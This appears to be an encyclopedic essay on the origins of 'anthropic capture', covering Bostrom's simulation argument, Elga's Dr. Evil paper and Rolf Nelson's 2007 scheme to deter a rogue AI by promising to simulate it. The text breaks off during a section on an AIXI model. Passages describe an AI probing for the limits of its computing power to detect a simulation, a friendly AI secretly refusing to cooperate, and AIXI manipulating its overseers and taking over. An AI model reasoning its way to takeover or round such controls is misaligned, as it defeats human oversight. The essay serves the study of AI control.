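# Origins of anthropic capture in early proposals for controlling AI

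## What anthropic capture means and the ideas that came before it

Anthropic capture is a proposed restraint on a superintelligent AI, one that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The AI's belief that it may be in a computer simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation will reward or punish it for what it does, would restrain it. The term comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, lists the idea under "capability control", Bostrom's class of methods that limit what an AI can do or gain, rather than what it wants. "Anthropic" here refers to anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers should infer from their own existence and position, not to the AI company of that name.

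Suppose an AI wants to prove as many theorems as it can and could seize every computer on Earth to do so. If it left humanity alone, it would prove one per cent fewer theorems. The AI also thinks there is a one in ten chance that its world is a simulation, whose makers will let it continue if it behaves and shut it down at once if it attempts a takeover. A takeover then yields 90 per cent of the maximum on average, and restraint yields 99 per cent, so the AI holds back. It would do so even if it didn't care about people, but only if it valued theorems proved inside a simulation as much as any others and gave the simulation that one in ten chance.

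The idea comes in two forms, which rest on different assumptions. In the first, people promise that they or their successors will simulate dangerous AIs and treat the copies according to how they behave. Rolf Nelson proposed this in 2007 and called it AI deterrence. An AI that hears of the promise knows who its simulators might be and what they would want from it, but it has to believe that they will keep their word. In the second form, the AI comes to suspect that it is in a simulation without any such promise, and has to guess what its simulators would want. A short definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site, covers both forms, since it requires only that the AI "thinks it might be in a simulation" and acts accordingly.

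Both forms rely on indexical uncertainty, also called self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable situations one is in, or which of several indistinguishable copies one is. A hotel guest who wakes in the dark may know the whole floor plan but not which room she is in. An AI might know that one real version of itself exists alongside many simulated ones, without knowing which one it is.

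### The SL4 circle and the rogue AI

Nelson published his proposal on SL4, a mailing list of the 2000s about superintelligence and the "singularity", the point at which smarter-than-human machines would take over technological development. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence had similar concerns. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported from the Institute's second annual summit that the Institute's chief goal was to make sure any such machine would be friendly to humans. At the time, "friendly AI" meant a superintelligence that serves human interests, and "rogue" or "unfriendly" AI meant one that pursues other goals at human expense. An unfriendly AI need not be malicious. Bailey heard the roughly 600 attendees discuss several possible fates, including an AI turning the entire Earth, people included, into "computronium",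 matter used as a computer.

The speed at which an AI might improve was one reason given for doubting that people could simply switch it off. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejected the Institute's position, complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he could find no clear written argument for it and had to assemble one himself. In his reconstruction, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a program that can reason about most things a person can) built without a provably friendly design would probably undergo a "hard takeoff", becoming far more capable than humans too quickly for anyone to intervene.

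The rest of the answer was that people would lose any contest of wits with the AI. Nelson's *Non-technical Introduction to the AI Deterrence Problem* (2007) concerns a rogue AGI over which people have "absolutely no power". In a technical draft posted on the same blog two weeks earlier, he assumes that the AGI predicts its makers' actions better than they can predict each other's. He also assumes that once they start to read its output, it has in effect taken over their minds. Under assumptions like these, a guard, a locked room or an off switch protects nobody for long, because the AI can persuade or trick whoever controls it.

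That left the AI's motives, which people on the list disagreed about. Bill Hibbard started a long discussion when he posted his *SIAI critique*, an attack on the Institute's guidelines for friendly AI, to SL4 and a sister list. One defender held that the guidelines concerned minds that derive their own values; Hibbard replied that values can only come from other values. The argument was still going three summers after Bostrom's paper on simulations appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Institute argued that Hibbard's approach, which relied on supervised learning and reinforcement, had a flaw common to all such training. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. Since there was no agreed method for making an AI friendly, it made sense to look for one that might control an AI whose goals had turned out wrong.

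### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom (2003) had already given a philosophical defence of the belief that such a fallback would exploit. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* argues that people should take seriously the possibility that they themselves live in a simulation. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, a draft had been circulating for a couple of years by then. Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky, among others, for comments.

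The argument assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the structure of a human brain in enough detail, for instance down to individual synapses. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind, with just enough of the environment to keep the simulated people from noticing gaps, would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so even at the upper estimate the simulation would use about a millionth of its capacity for one second. A "posthuman" civilisation, one that had reached technological maturity, could therefore run a vast number of these "ancestor-simulations" using only a small fraction of its computing power.

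The next step is a count. Let P be the fraction of civilisations at the human level that survive to become posthuman, I the fraction of those that take an interest in ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. For every real history there are then P × I × N simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of all human-like observers who live in simulations is

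(P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1).

Some invented figures show how this behaves. If one civilisation in a hundred survives, one in a hundred of the survivors takes an interest, and each of those runs a million simulations, then P × I × N is 100, and 100 observers out of every 101 live in a simulation. Since N could be far larger than a million, the fraction falls well short of one only if P or I is tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

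1. Almost no civilisation at the human level survives to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He does not claim to know which. His suggestion is to divide one's credence, or degree of belief, about evenly among them.

The third proposition concerns observers in general. To draw a conclusion about oneself from it, Bostrom adds a premise he calls a "bland indifference principle". Under this principle, if a fraction x of observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing about your own experiences bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you are should be x. He compares this to a case where x per cent of people carry a stretch of junk DNA with no visible effects. Anyone who has not taken a gene test should put their chance of carrying it at x per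 cent, however much people differ in other ways.

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom comes very close to anthropic capture when he considers what living in a simulation might imply. The inhabitants of a simulation might build simulations of their own, so reality could have many levels resting on one "basement-level", the physical world that nobody simulates. If nobody can be sure of living at that bottom level, Bostrom writes, everybody has to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them, "based perhaps on moral criteria". Even the basement civilisation may then have a reason to behave ethically, which gives everyone above it more reason to do the same, in what he calls "a truly virtuous circle".

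This is the unpromised form of the idea, applied to civilisations instead of an AI. Bostrom offers it as speculation, qualified by "perhaps", and gives no argument that simulators would prefer moral conduct to any other kind. A few paragraphs later he writes that the implications for humans are "not all that radical", since the ordinary study of the world remains the best guide to how any simulators have set it up. He also points out that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too many resources, in which case the simulators would probably end the run just before its inhabitants became posthuman. This weakens the case for anthropic capture, because an AI that had already become superintelligent could take its continued existence as a sign that its world was real. Bostrom does not draw this connection himself.

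### Elga's Dr. Evil

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes captors who state exactly what they want, whereas Bostrom's simulators are strangers whose preferences are unknown. The paper appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2004, following a 2002 preprint.

Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force cannot reach him, so it tells him in a message that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment, and Dup is reading the same message now. If, within ten minutes, Dup takes the steps that would deactivate the real station and surrenders, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that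 the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

Dr. Evil could ignore the threat, since he is certain that he is Dr. Evil and that his station is impregnable, and he doesn't care what happens to a copy in a laboratory. Elga argues instead that Dr. Evil cannot tell whether he is himself or Dup, because the two are in the same state of mind, and that his plans are not worth the risk of torture.

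He compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of a car who will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by then having forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he cannot use his memory to tell the time. Dr. Evil likewise cannot use his memory to tell whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because both remember growing up as an evil mastermind.

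Elga turns this into a general principle using "centered worlds". A centered world is a complete description of a possible world plus a specified person and time in it. Two centered worlds are "similar" if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres cannot tell their situations apart. Elga's principle, INDIFFERENCE, is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. Without the restriction to a single possible world, everyone would have to think it as likely as not that they were a brain in a vat, which Elga calls absurd. The Force's message works on Dr. Evil because he is sure that Dup exists. The principle would not apply if the message only vaguely suggested that he *might* be in a laboratory.

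To show that the credences should be exactly equal, Elga uses a coin. Researchers duplicate a man named Al in his sleep and also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, which has no influence on the duplication. Al wakes to four possibilities: heads or tails, and on either result he may be Al or the duplicate. Elga needs three premises:

- Al's credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
- It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al.
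- It should also be 10 per cent if he learns that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

These premises determine all four probabilities. The last two make "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" equally likely, so each gets 45 per cent. The two heads cases then get 5 per cent each, so Al should be 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

The last premise is the controversial one. Elga defends it by changing the story so that only one of the two men ever wakes: Al if the coin lands heads, the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows exactly what the premise supposes he learns. He would remember being Al in either case, so Al could foresee that whoever woke and trusted those memories would be sure of heads, even though the coin lands tails nine times in ten. Elga concludes that the man who wakes should not rely on these memories, and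 that his credence in heads should stay at 10 per cent, as Al's was the night before.

Under this principle, Dr. Evil should have a credence of one half that he is Dup. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but adds that he is "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and each facing torture if it ever surrendered. With 300 of them, he would put his chance of being Dup at 1 in 302 and would have far more to fear from surrendering than from refusing. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil by making millions. Elga dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race". The worry is greater if the target is a superintelligence, which might be able to copy itself easily.

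Brian Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) rejects the principle itself by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same definite probability, but nobody has comparable grounds for a definite probability that a nuclear attack will hit an American city this century. Weatherson thinks "I am the duplicate" is uncertain in the same way as the nuclear attack. Fairness between the two hypotheses requires only that Dr. Evil treat them alike, which he can do by giving each the same range of probabilities, say from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1. On this view, Elga's argument fails at the step where only one man wakes. That man learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his probability for heads, which had been exactly 10 per cent, becomes as vague as his probability that he is Al.

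Weatherson draws an analogy with a gambler who rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. A neighbour who hears him celebrating learns that the number on the die matches the winning horse. If she knows nothing about the horses, she can no longer say that the chance he rolled a two is one in six.

The best available reply comes from Bostrom, who made it in defence of his own principle. In *Bostrom's response to my discussion* (2011), an exchange on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, he imagines a series of cases in which 90, 98, 99 and then 99.9 per cent of the people with one's observations live in simulations. At 100 per cent one could deduce that one is in a simulation, so it seems reasonable for credence to rise gradually towards certainty as the percentage grows. He was answering an objection from externalism, the view that a person's evidence depends partly on their actual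 surroundings, so that someone in the real world may have evidence that a simulated twin lacks. But the series is also a problem for Weatherson's widest ranges, because someone whose credence still ran from 0 to 1 at 99.9 per cent would have to jump to certainty at 100. A defender of ranges could let them narrow as the copies multiply, but that would concede most of what a threat like the Force's requires, provided the Force makes enough copies. The reply is much weaker when there is only one duplicate, and a Dr. Evil who has no definite credence that he is Dup has no clear obligation to surrender.

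### What was missing before 2007

By 2004, Bostrom had described simulators who might judge the people they simulate, and Elga had described a threat that works by making its target unsure which copy he is. Neither scenario targeted an AI. Elga's target, Dr. Evil, fears torture, but an AI may care only about its goal, so a threat against it would have to endanger that goal.

The other gap was who would carry out the threat. The Philosophy Defense Force already exists and already holds Dup, and Elga stipulates that it is truthful. People facing a rogue AI would have none of these advantages. They could not copy a mind far beyond their own, and they would not be around to try once the AI had won. Somebody else would have to run the simulations, and nobody had yet proposed a future friendly AI that was powerful enough to do it and bound by a promise humans had made in advance. Dr. Evil and Dup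 live in the same world at the same time, but a friendly AI built instead of the rogue one would belong to a different course of history. Elga's principle does not cover that case, so the rogue AI would also need some reason to think the friendlier history was likely enough to worry about.

Nelson supplied both missing pieces in 2007, and he did not get them from Elga. In his blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (29 December 2007), he reports that he had just noticed Elga's paper through a link in a comment, weeks after setting out his own scheme. He calls Elga's approach similar, "but with humans rather than AI's", and guesses that Elga, if asked, would admit that he would not let himself be deterred. Nelson did already know Bostrom's paper. In his introduction of early November, he tells readers to read it first and then turns to the rogue AI.

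## 2007: Rolf Nelson's promise to simulate a rogue AI

Nelson posted his proposal to the SL4 mailing list in August 2007, judging by the message's place in the archive, and developed it that autumn on his own blog. The short message starts from a deliberately simple world in which only two things can happen.

In the first scenario, someone invents a strong friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the second, someone accidentally unleashes a strong rogue AI in the same year, and its only goal is to perform a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the Internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the Earth into computronium to work on C. The human race would die as a side effect. Nelson doesn't say what C is. An ordinary laptop can produce 400 digits of pi in well under a second, so C must be much harder, or else the AI would use the planet for a related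 purpose, such as preventing interruptions.

Nelson then asks the reader to assume that nothing anyone does before 2040 can make the friendly scenario more likely, so safety research and political campaigns are no use. What Nelson calls the AI Deterrence problem is whether somebody living in 2007, who will still be alive well after 2040, can do anything else to stop the rogue AI from destroying mankind.

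People are helpless in the rogue scenario. In the friendly one, they have a superintelligent ally and presumably a great deal of computing power, but no rogue AI to use them against. Nelson wants to use the strength people would have in the friendly scenario to influence the AI in the rogue one. Nothing can pass between the two histories, so the influence has to come from something they share, such as a promise made in 2007, before they diverge in 2040.

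### The terms of the promise

Nelson's first version, which he labels a proof of concept, is a promise that someone makes "loudly, publicly, and credibly". If the friendly scenario comes about, the promiser will do the following:

1. Once things have settled down, say in 2050, she asks the friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead.
2. The friendly AI gives this copy the beliefs, goals, inputs and observations that the original would have had.
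3. She lets the copy run until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind.
4. If the copy goes ahead, she pulls the plug, and it never calculates C.
5. If it repents, rewrites its code to become friendly and calculates C in some harmless way, she lets it finish.

Nobody in the rogue scenario ever runs a copy. But the rogue AI has read the promise and can't be sure whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050. If it destroys mankind and is the copy, it loses C. Nelson claims only that the threat may deter it.

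C is a convenient goal for a threat of this kind. A calculation that finishes inside a simulation has still been carried out on real hardware, so the copy has as much to gain or lose as the original. The calculation is also finite, so the promiser can reward the copy in full. Nelson doesn't discuss in his message how the promise would work on an AI with a different kind of goal.

In return, Nelson asks the AI to rewrite its own code to be friendly, so that it no longer wants to take over. If it merely postponed its takeover, it could resume the plan once it became convinced that it was not in a simulation, perhaps after years in which nobody had intervened. By October, he was asking for less. In a technical draft on his blog, the AI still seizes control of the world and keeps its original goal, but leaves people reasonable autonomy wherever it can do so without substantial risk to itself.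 He named this the "Grudgingly Friendly Outcome".

### What the rogue AI has to read and see

The detail about absorbing the Internet is essential because that is how the AI would learn of the promise, which gives it grounds for thinking that such copies might exist and sets the terms on which they survive. Without the promise, the AI would have to guess what any simulators wanted.

The promise also has to be made in advance. Someone who first thought of the scheme in 2050, when she already had a friendly AI, could simulate as many copies of the rogue AI as she liked. But in the history where the rogue AI won, it would have found no such promise on the Internet. The October draft describes people as having a "first-mover" advantage because, though far weaker than the AI, they can act before it exists.

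The copy must have read the promise too, because its observations have to match the original's. Otherwise, the AI might be able to tell which of the two it was. Suppose the friendly AI could not reproduce some feature of the real world, and the rogue AI could predict which one. The rogue AI could then decide to take over if it observed that feature and behave if it did not. The copy would behave and receive the promised reward, but the original would still take over.

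Because the original and the copy observe the same things, they also make the same decision. A program run twice on the same inputs produces the same outputs, provided that any random numbers it uses are also the same. The AI therefore cannot take over if it is the original and behave if it is the copy. It has to choose the single decision that does best across both possibilities.

This demands a lot of the friendly AI, which has to reconstruct a mind that never existed and everything that mind would have seen in a history that never happened. The threat can work with less than a perfect match, however. If the original cannot tell which details a copy would see, it cannot use them to rule out being one. Nelson said the match was meant to ensure that neither AI has a reliable way of knowing which it is. In the October draft, he left for future work whether the friendly AI could use a "cardboard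 box" with the right inputs and outputs instead of a whole simulated world.

### When the rogue AI would comply

The message contains no formula for when the threat succeeds, but Nelson's set-up is simple enough to supply one. Let *p* be the probability the AI assigns to being a copy. Suppose that a takeover is certain to get C calculated if the AI is the original and certain to fail if it is a copy. A takeover then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose also that compliance gets C calculated with probability *c* in either case. This will be somewhat below 1, since an AI that leaves the Earth alone has less computing power and runs more risk of interruption. An AI that cares only about C should comply if

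*c* > 1 − *p*.

The condition is easier to interpret when written as *p* > 1 − *c*. The probability the AI assigns to being a copy must exceed its chance of losing C by complying. If complying carries a 5 per cent risk of losing C, any probability above 5 per cent is enough. In Nelson's October draft, the AI gives up even less by complying, only a thousandth of its expected reward, so it needs a probability of just over 0.1 per cent.

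The value of *p* depends on how likely the AI thinks the friendly scenario was and on how many copies people would run in it. Let *q* be the AI's probability for the friendly scenario and *N* the number of copies. There is then a chance *q* of a history with *N* copies, and a chance 1 − *q* of a history with one original. If every copy counts equally, and for as much as the original, the copies have a combined weight of *qN* against 1 − *q* for the original, so

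*p* = *qN* / (*qN* + 1 − *q*).

The table shows what follows from some invented figures, with *c* fixed at 0.95.

| Chance of the friendly scenario (*q*) | Number of copies (*N*) | Probability of being a copy (*p*) | Chance that a takeover succeeds (1 − *p*) | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | comply |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.990 | take over |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.952 | take over |
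| 0.01 | 6 | 0.057 | 0.943 | comply |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.092 | 0.908 | comply |

With a single copy, *p* is equal to *q*, so an AI that gives the friendly scenario a one in ten chance complies, but one that gives it a one in a hundred chance does not. Six copies are enough to make the second AI comply too. If an AI gave the friendly scenario only a one in a million chance, the promiser would need about 53,000 copies, which a civilisation with a superintelligence to help it might still be able to run.

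This argument assumes that every copy counts equally, but the AI might not share that assumption. It might first decide how likely each history is, and then ask which of the minds in that history it could be. In the friendly history, every mind in its position is a copy, whether there is one or a million. An AI that reasoned in this order would set *p* equal to *q*, and at *q* = 0.01 no number of copies would stop it. Elga's principle doesn't settle the matter, since the two histories are different possible worlds. Nelson wrote in his original message that whether the promise deters the AI probably depends on the AI's implicit philosophical beliefs about probability.

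The calculation also shows that the promise works only if it includes both the punishment and the reward. If the promiser unplugged every copy, a copy would lose C whatever it did. The AI could therefore ignore the possibility that it was a copy, and if it was the original, it would do better to take over. If she let every copy finish, the AI would lose nothing by taking over in the simulation, and a takeover would still be the surer route to C in reality. The scheme would therefore fail if the rogue AI could foresee that the promiser would switch off compliant copies to save electricity.

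The assumption that a real takeover would certainly succeed is more pessimistic than necessary. If it succeeds only with probability *s*, the AI complies when *c* > *s*(1 − *p*), and any real chance of human resistance makes this condition easier to satisfy. But Nelson was interested in the case where resistance is hopeless, so *s* is close to 1.

### Letting the friendly AI choose the promise

Someone making this promise in 2007 would have to guess at most of these quantities. If she promised one copy when the AI would have needed six, she would fail even though she could easily have simulated five more. She might also ask for too much in return, or choose a reward that the AI didn't value.

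Nelson's second proposal, which he considered more powerful, avoids the guesswork. The friendly AI and the rogue AI are both smarter than people, so he suggests that people "let them do the heavy thinking". The promiser commits to asking the friendly AI in 2050 which of all the concrete promises she could have made in 2007 would have been most effective at enticing a rogue AI into becoming friendly. She will then pretend that she made that promise in 2007 and act on it. Nelson calls this a "second-order" promise, as opposed to a first-order promise to do some particular thing.

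The rogue AI of 2040 never reads the concrete promise, because nobody writes it down before 2050, and in the rogue AI's own history nobody ever does. It has read only the procedure for choosing a promise, so it has to work out which one the friendly AI would choose. If, for example, the friendly scenario has a one in a hundred chance, a friendly AI that could do the arithmetic would choose a promise of at least six copies. A rogue AI that expected this choice would comply, even though the human who made the second-order promise had never thought about the number of copies.

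This flexibility gives the rogue AI more to predict. A superintelligence should be able to judge fairly well whether a human means her first-order promise. With the second-order promise, it also has to predict the conclusions of a mind comparable to its own. If it expects the friendly AI to conclude that no promise would have worked, it has no reason to hold back. Nelson also admits there is some danger that the friendly AI would "surreptitiously refuse to cooperate". He says he would do what he could after the singularity to minimise that chance, but doesn't explain how a human would detect a superintelligence's secret refusal.

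### The Open Promise

By November, Nelson had taken this idea a step further. In *The Open Promise*, which he posted on 7 November 2007, he no longer specifies that the promise has to be about rogue AIs. He imagines a set of "candidate promises" whose wording nobody needs to know before the singularity, and sets conditions for belonging to it. He announces four conditions but numbers only three, perhaps because the second has two parts:

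1. **No prior knowledge required.** Keeping the promise takes no action before the singularity.
2. **Easy to fulfil.** Keeping it takes about .00001 or less of the promisers' resources after the singularity, or one part in 100,000. It also never requires anything that society at that time considers blatantly unethical, and it exempts each individual from anything he himself considers blatantly unethical.
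3. **Beneficial.** Committing to it publicly beforehand, without knowing its text, raises expected utility by a factor of .00001 or more, both for humanity and for the promisers.

Nelson's example for the third condition is a promise that lowers the chance of humanity's destruction from 50 per cent to less than 49.9995 per cent. He measures utility by humanity's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

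The Open Promise commits the promisers to ask an AGI, after the singularity, to examine this set. If the set is empty, the promisers owe nothing. If it isn't, the AGI picks one of the best candidates, preferring those that add more expected utility and use fewer resources, with more weight on utility. The promisers then carry it out.

Together, the two thresholds mean that the promisers can expect at worst to break even, provided they value the future in proportion to the resources they have in it and count a future ruled by a rogue AI as worth nothing. Keeping the promise uses at most one part in 100,000 of the resources they have if things go well, and making it raises the value they can expect from the future by at least as much.

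The condition about ethics addresses an objection that the SL4 message had left open. Simulating a mind in order to threaten it might be wrong, and people in 2007 could not know what a later society would think of the practice. Nelson gives the example of a future rule against inflicting pain on simulated beings. A promise that required anyone to break that rule would not qualify. His original scheme might qualify, because unplugging an AI before it finishes a calculation need not involve pain. But it would not qualify if the society of 2050 regarded unplugging the AI as killing, and the rogue AI would have to take that possibility into account as well.

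The wording had also changed from "I" to "we". The August version assumed that one person would survive to sit down with the friendly AI and have some say over what it did. In the Open Promise, a group makes the commitment, and its members use whatever share of the future they end up with to fulfill it. Two days earlier, Nelson had opened a comment thread on strategy and logistics, in case the basic approach turned out to be sound.

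Nelson now treats deterring a rogue AI as one use of the promise and allows that there may be others. He cites it as a proof of concept that suitable promises may exist, and adds that the AGI might find a completely different approach that he would have missed or wrongly dismissed. He asks readers whether they can think of a suitable promise that has nothing to do with an unfriendly AI. He had found only one, in a scenario he called "contrived and improbable".

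The Open Promise is a weaker deterrent than its predecessors. Under the August version, a rogue AI could read exactly what would happen to it, but under the November version it has to work out whether the set contains any promises, whether the best one concerns AIs like itself and, if so, what that promise would offer. The advantage is that people who would never sign up to simulate a hostile superintelligence might agree to do something easy, decent and useful that a wiser mind will choose for them later.

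### Whether anyone would keep it

When the time comes to run the copies, the promisers are already safe and have nothing to gain from doing so. The people the promise was supposed to protect live in a history that did not happen, and no later decision can affect them. The promise could only have helped by being believed in 2040, but a rogue AI good at predicting people would believe it only if the promisers were going to keep it in 2050. They would therefore need to precommit, binding themselves in advance to an action they will later have no other reason to take.

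In a comment on Nelson's blog post *Things that could go wrong* (9 December 2007), Michael Vassar wrote that people might simply be incapable of the necessary precommitment once they had succeeded in creating a friendly AI. Nelson replied that Vassar had made good points, and he included the problem as the "credibility gap" in a revised list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). People might no longer want to honour what they had endorsed before the singularity, or, if the policy was vague, they might fulfil it in some trivial, convenient way that achieved nothing. The second possibility is a particular problem for the Open Promise, which is deliberately vague.

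Keeping the promise would take few resources, which is a partial answer. Most people keep small promises even after the reason for them has gone, and a hundred-thousandth of one's resources is a small promise if those resources are vast. The rogue AI also doesn't have to be certain that people will keep their word. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they will, the weight of the copies in the formula for *p* halves, and doubling the number of copies makes up for it. In the example with *q* = 0.01, the promisers would need eleven copies instead of six. This again requires the AI to count every copy equally. If it doesn't, any doubt about human honesty reduces *p*, and extra copies cannot restore it.

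It is less clear whether the promisers would have enough computing power for the simulation. On Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind at least ten times a second using one part in 100,000 of its capacity. But those simulations only have to convince human beings. In a comment on the December post, Nelson passed on a point from an email by gwern0, that the AI might deliberately use more and more computing power to find out whether its universe had a limit. Nelson thought this would defeat the scheme only if the simulators could neither deter the AI from probing nor fake the result. To deter it, the promisers could extend the original threat and say they would also unplug any copy that ran such a test. An AI with enough reason to comply with the rest of the promise might comply with this too, as long as it lost little by giving up the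 test.

### Nelson's estimate of the odds

In his non-technical introduction of 5 November, Nelson grants that he and the reader would never accept this reasoning and would dismiss it as an "idiotic argument". He says nobody has changed how they live after reading Bostrom's paper. But he asks whether a rogue AGI might, under some circumstances, accept an argument that people reject.

Nelson's promise might sway an AI even though Bostrom's argument leaves people indifferent. Bostrom's readers don't know what any simulators would want from them, so the argument gives them nothing to do differently, whereas Nelson's AI has read a specific offer. But this can't fully explain people's indifference if, as Nelson guessed, even Elga would turn down the specific offer made to Dr. Evil. If that refusal comes from something that powerful minds in general share, rather than a human quirk, the promise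 will fail however credible it is.

The sidebar of Nelson's blog described the scheme as a possible "last line of defense". In his December post, he explained that he wrote "possible" and "last" instead of "foolproof" and "first" because so many things could go wrong. He gave no figure for the chance of success, which seemed to him small but not negligible. People would have to be "pretty lucky to pull it off", but with so much at stake, he thought the attempt might be worth making.

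The Open Promise suggests how small a chance of success Nelson would have accepted. If humanity faces a 50 per cent risk of destruction by a rogue AI, the promise meets his threshold as long as it would stop one such AI in 100,000, assuming that life under a deterred AI is about as good as life under a friendly one. But an equally small chance of doing harm would cancel the benefit, and the December post does not weigh any such risk against the chance of success. The 2012 list includes two such risks: a rogue AI might retaliate against what it saw as coercion, and a simulated one might escape.

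## 2007 to 2012: Nelson's formal model and his own list of failures

In August 2007, Nelson had written that whether his promise would deter a rogue AI probably depends on what the AI implicitly believes about probability. His technical draft of 21 October, *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), tries to work out whether the promise would deter AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent whose beliefs follow from an explicit formula. He presented the draft as the beginning of one attempt, which used "many unrealistic postulates".

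### An agent that favours short explanations

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI as a definition of intelligence that sets aside the limits of real computers. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes an agent that interacts with its environment in cycles, each time sending out an action and getting back an observation and a reward. It aims to maximize the sum of its future rewards. It doesn't know in advance what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its inputs, discards those that don't fit what it has seen, and weights the rest by length. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Hutter justifies this by Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve preference.

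No computer could run AIXI. In *AIXI*, Yudkowsky and Muhia compare it to a perfect rolling sphere, an unrealistic case that a student has to be able to picture before trying anything more complicated. Nelson used a variant called AIXItl, which a computer could run in principle. Hutter had outlined the method in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In each cycle, AIXItl runs every program up to a fixed length *l* for up to a fixed time *t*, then picks the best output. This takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. Even if *l* were only 100 bits, AIXItl would need about 10³⁰ times as long as any one of the programs it runs, and this gap causes a problem for Nelson's scheme later on.

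### Nelson's simplified world

Nelson places AIXItl in an imaginary world whose inhabitants reason much as people do, and makes three simplifying assumptions:

- **Binary reward.** In each cycle the AI gets a reward of either 0 or 1.
- **Indestructibility.** Once a copy of the AI exists, some odd law of physics guarantees that nothing can destroy it.
- **A world the AI can deduce.** After watching its surroundings and the effects of its own outputs for a limited time, the AI finds one program, or a small number of them, far shorter than any other explanation of its inputs.

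A program of this kind contains the laws of nature, a string of random numbers for unpredictable events, and instructions for finding the AI's input and output channels in the world. It calculates everything except what happens inside the AI.

The assumption of indestructibility makes the world match what AIXI already assumes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", an agent that sees itself as outside its environment, where nothing can overwrite the rule it uses to choose actions. They mention the common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Nelson's version of the threat works even though such an agent seems unlikely to believe it may be in a simulation, because AIXI only has to be uncertain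 about where its inputs come from. It can consider the possibility that a friendly AI is feeding it false observations without considering what is running its own mind.

AIXI would not be friendly by default. Hutter himself warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. In Nelson's "UnFriendly Outcome", AIXI tricks the inhabitants into building robots that hold down its reward button permanently, then jails or eliminates them so that nobody can dismantle the robots. Nelson sets the value of this outcome to AIXI at 1, and the value of the "Grudgingly Friendly Outcome", in which AIXI leaves people reasonable autonomy, at 0.999.

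### The coin puzzle

Alice and Bob separately offer to build a friendly AI. One is a super-genius who will succeed, and the other is only a normal genius who will build AIXI by mistake. Nobody can find out which is which until it is too late, so choosing by coin toss gives an even chance of disaster. The puzzle is how to improve those odds. For convenience, Nelson supposes that Alice would succeed.

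His main solution is for Alice to announce, before the toss, what her friendly AI will do if she wins. Bob may have to make the same announcement, since nobody knows yet that he couldn't carry it out. The friendly AI will have these characteristics:

1. It will build an AIXI and feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won and built it by accident.
2. If it cannot calculate how the environment would respond to something AIXI does, it will cut off all of AIXI's reward.
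3. It will shut AIXI off unless AIXI brings about the Grudgingly Friendly Outcome.
4. It will be "transparent", which means that AIXI can go on predicting what Alice and the friendly AI will do.
5. It will otherwise behave in a friendly way.

The rule about incalculable responses closes a loophole, because AIXI might otherwise do something so strange that the simulation would break down. Since nothing in this world can destroy AIXI, shutting it off presumably also means giving it a reward of 0 in every cycle.

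Then they toss the coin. Whoever wins, AIXI starts with the same inputs, so it makes the same decision, as in the August version. Nelson claims that the announcement can raise the chance of some sort of friendly outcome from 50 to about 100 per cent.

### The ten-bit margin

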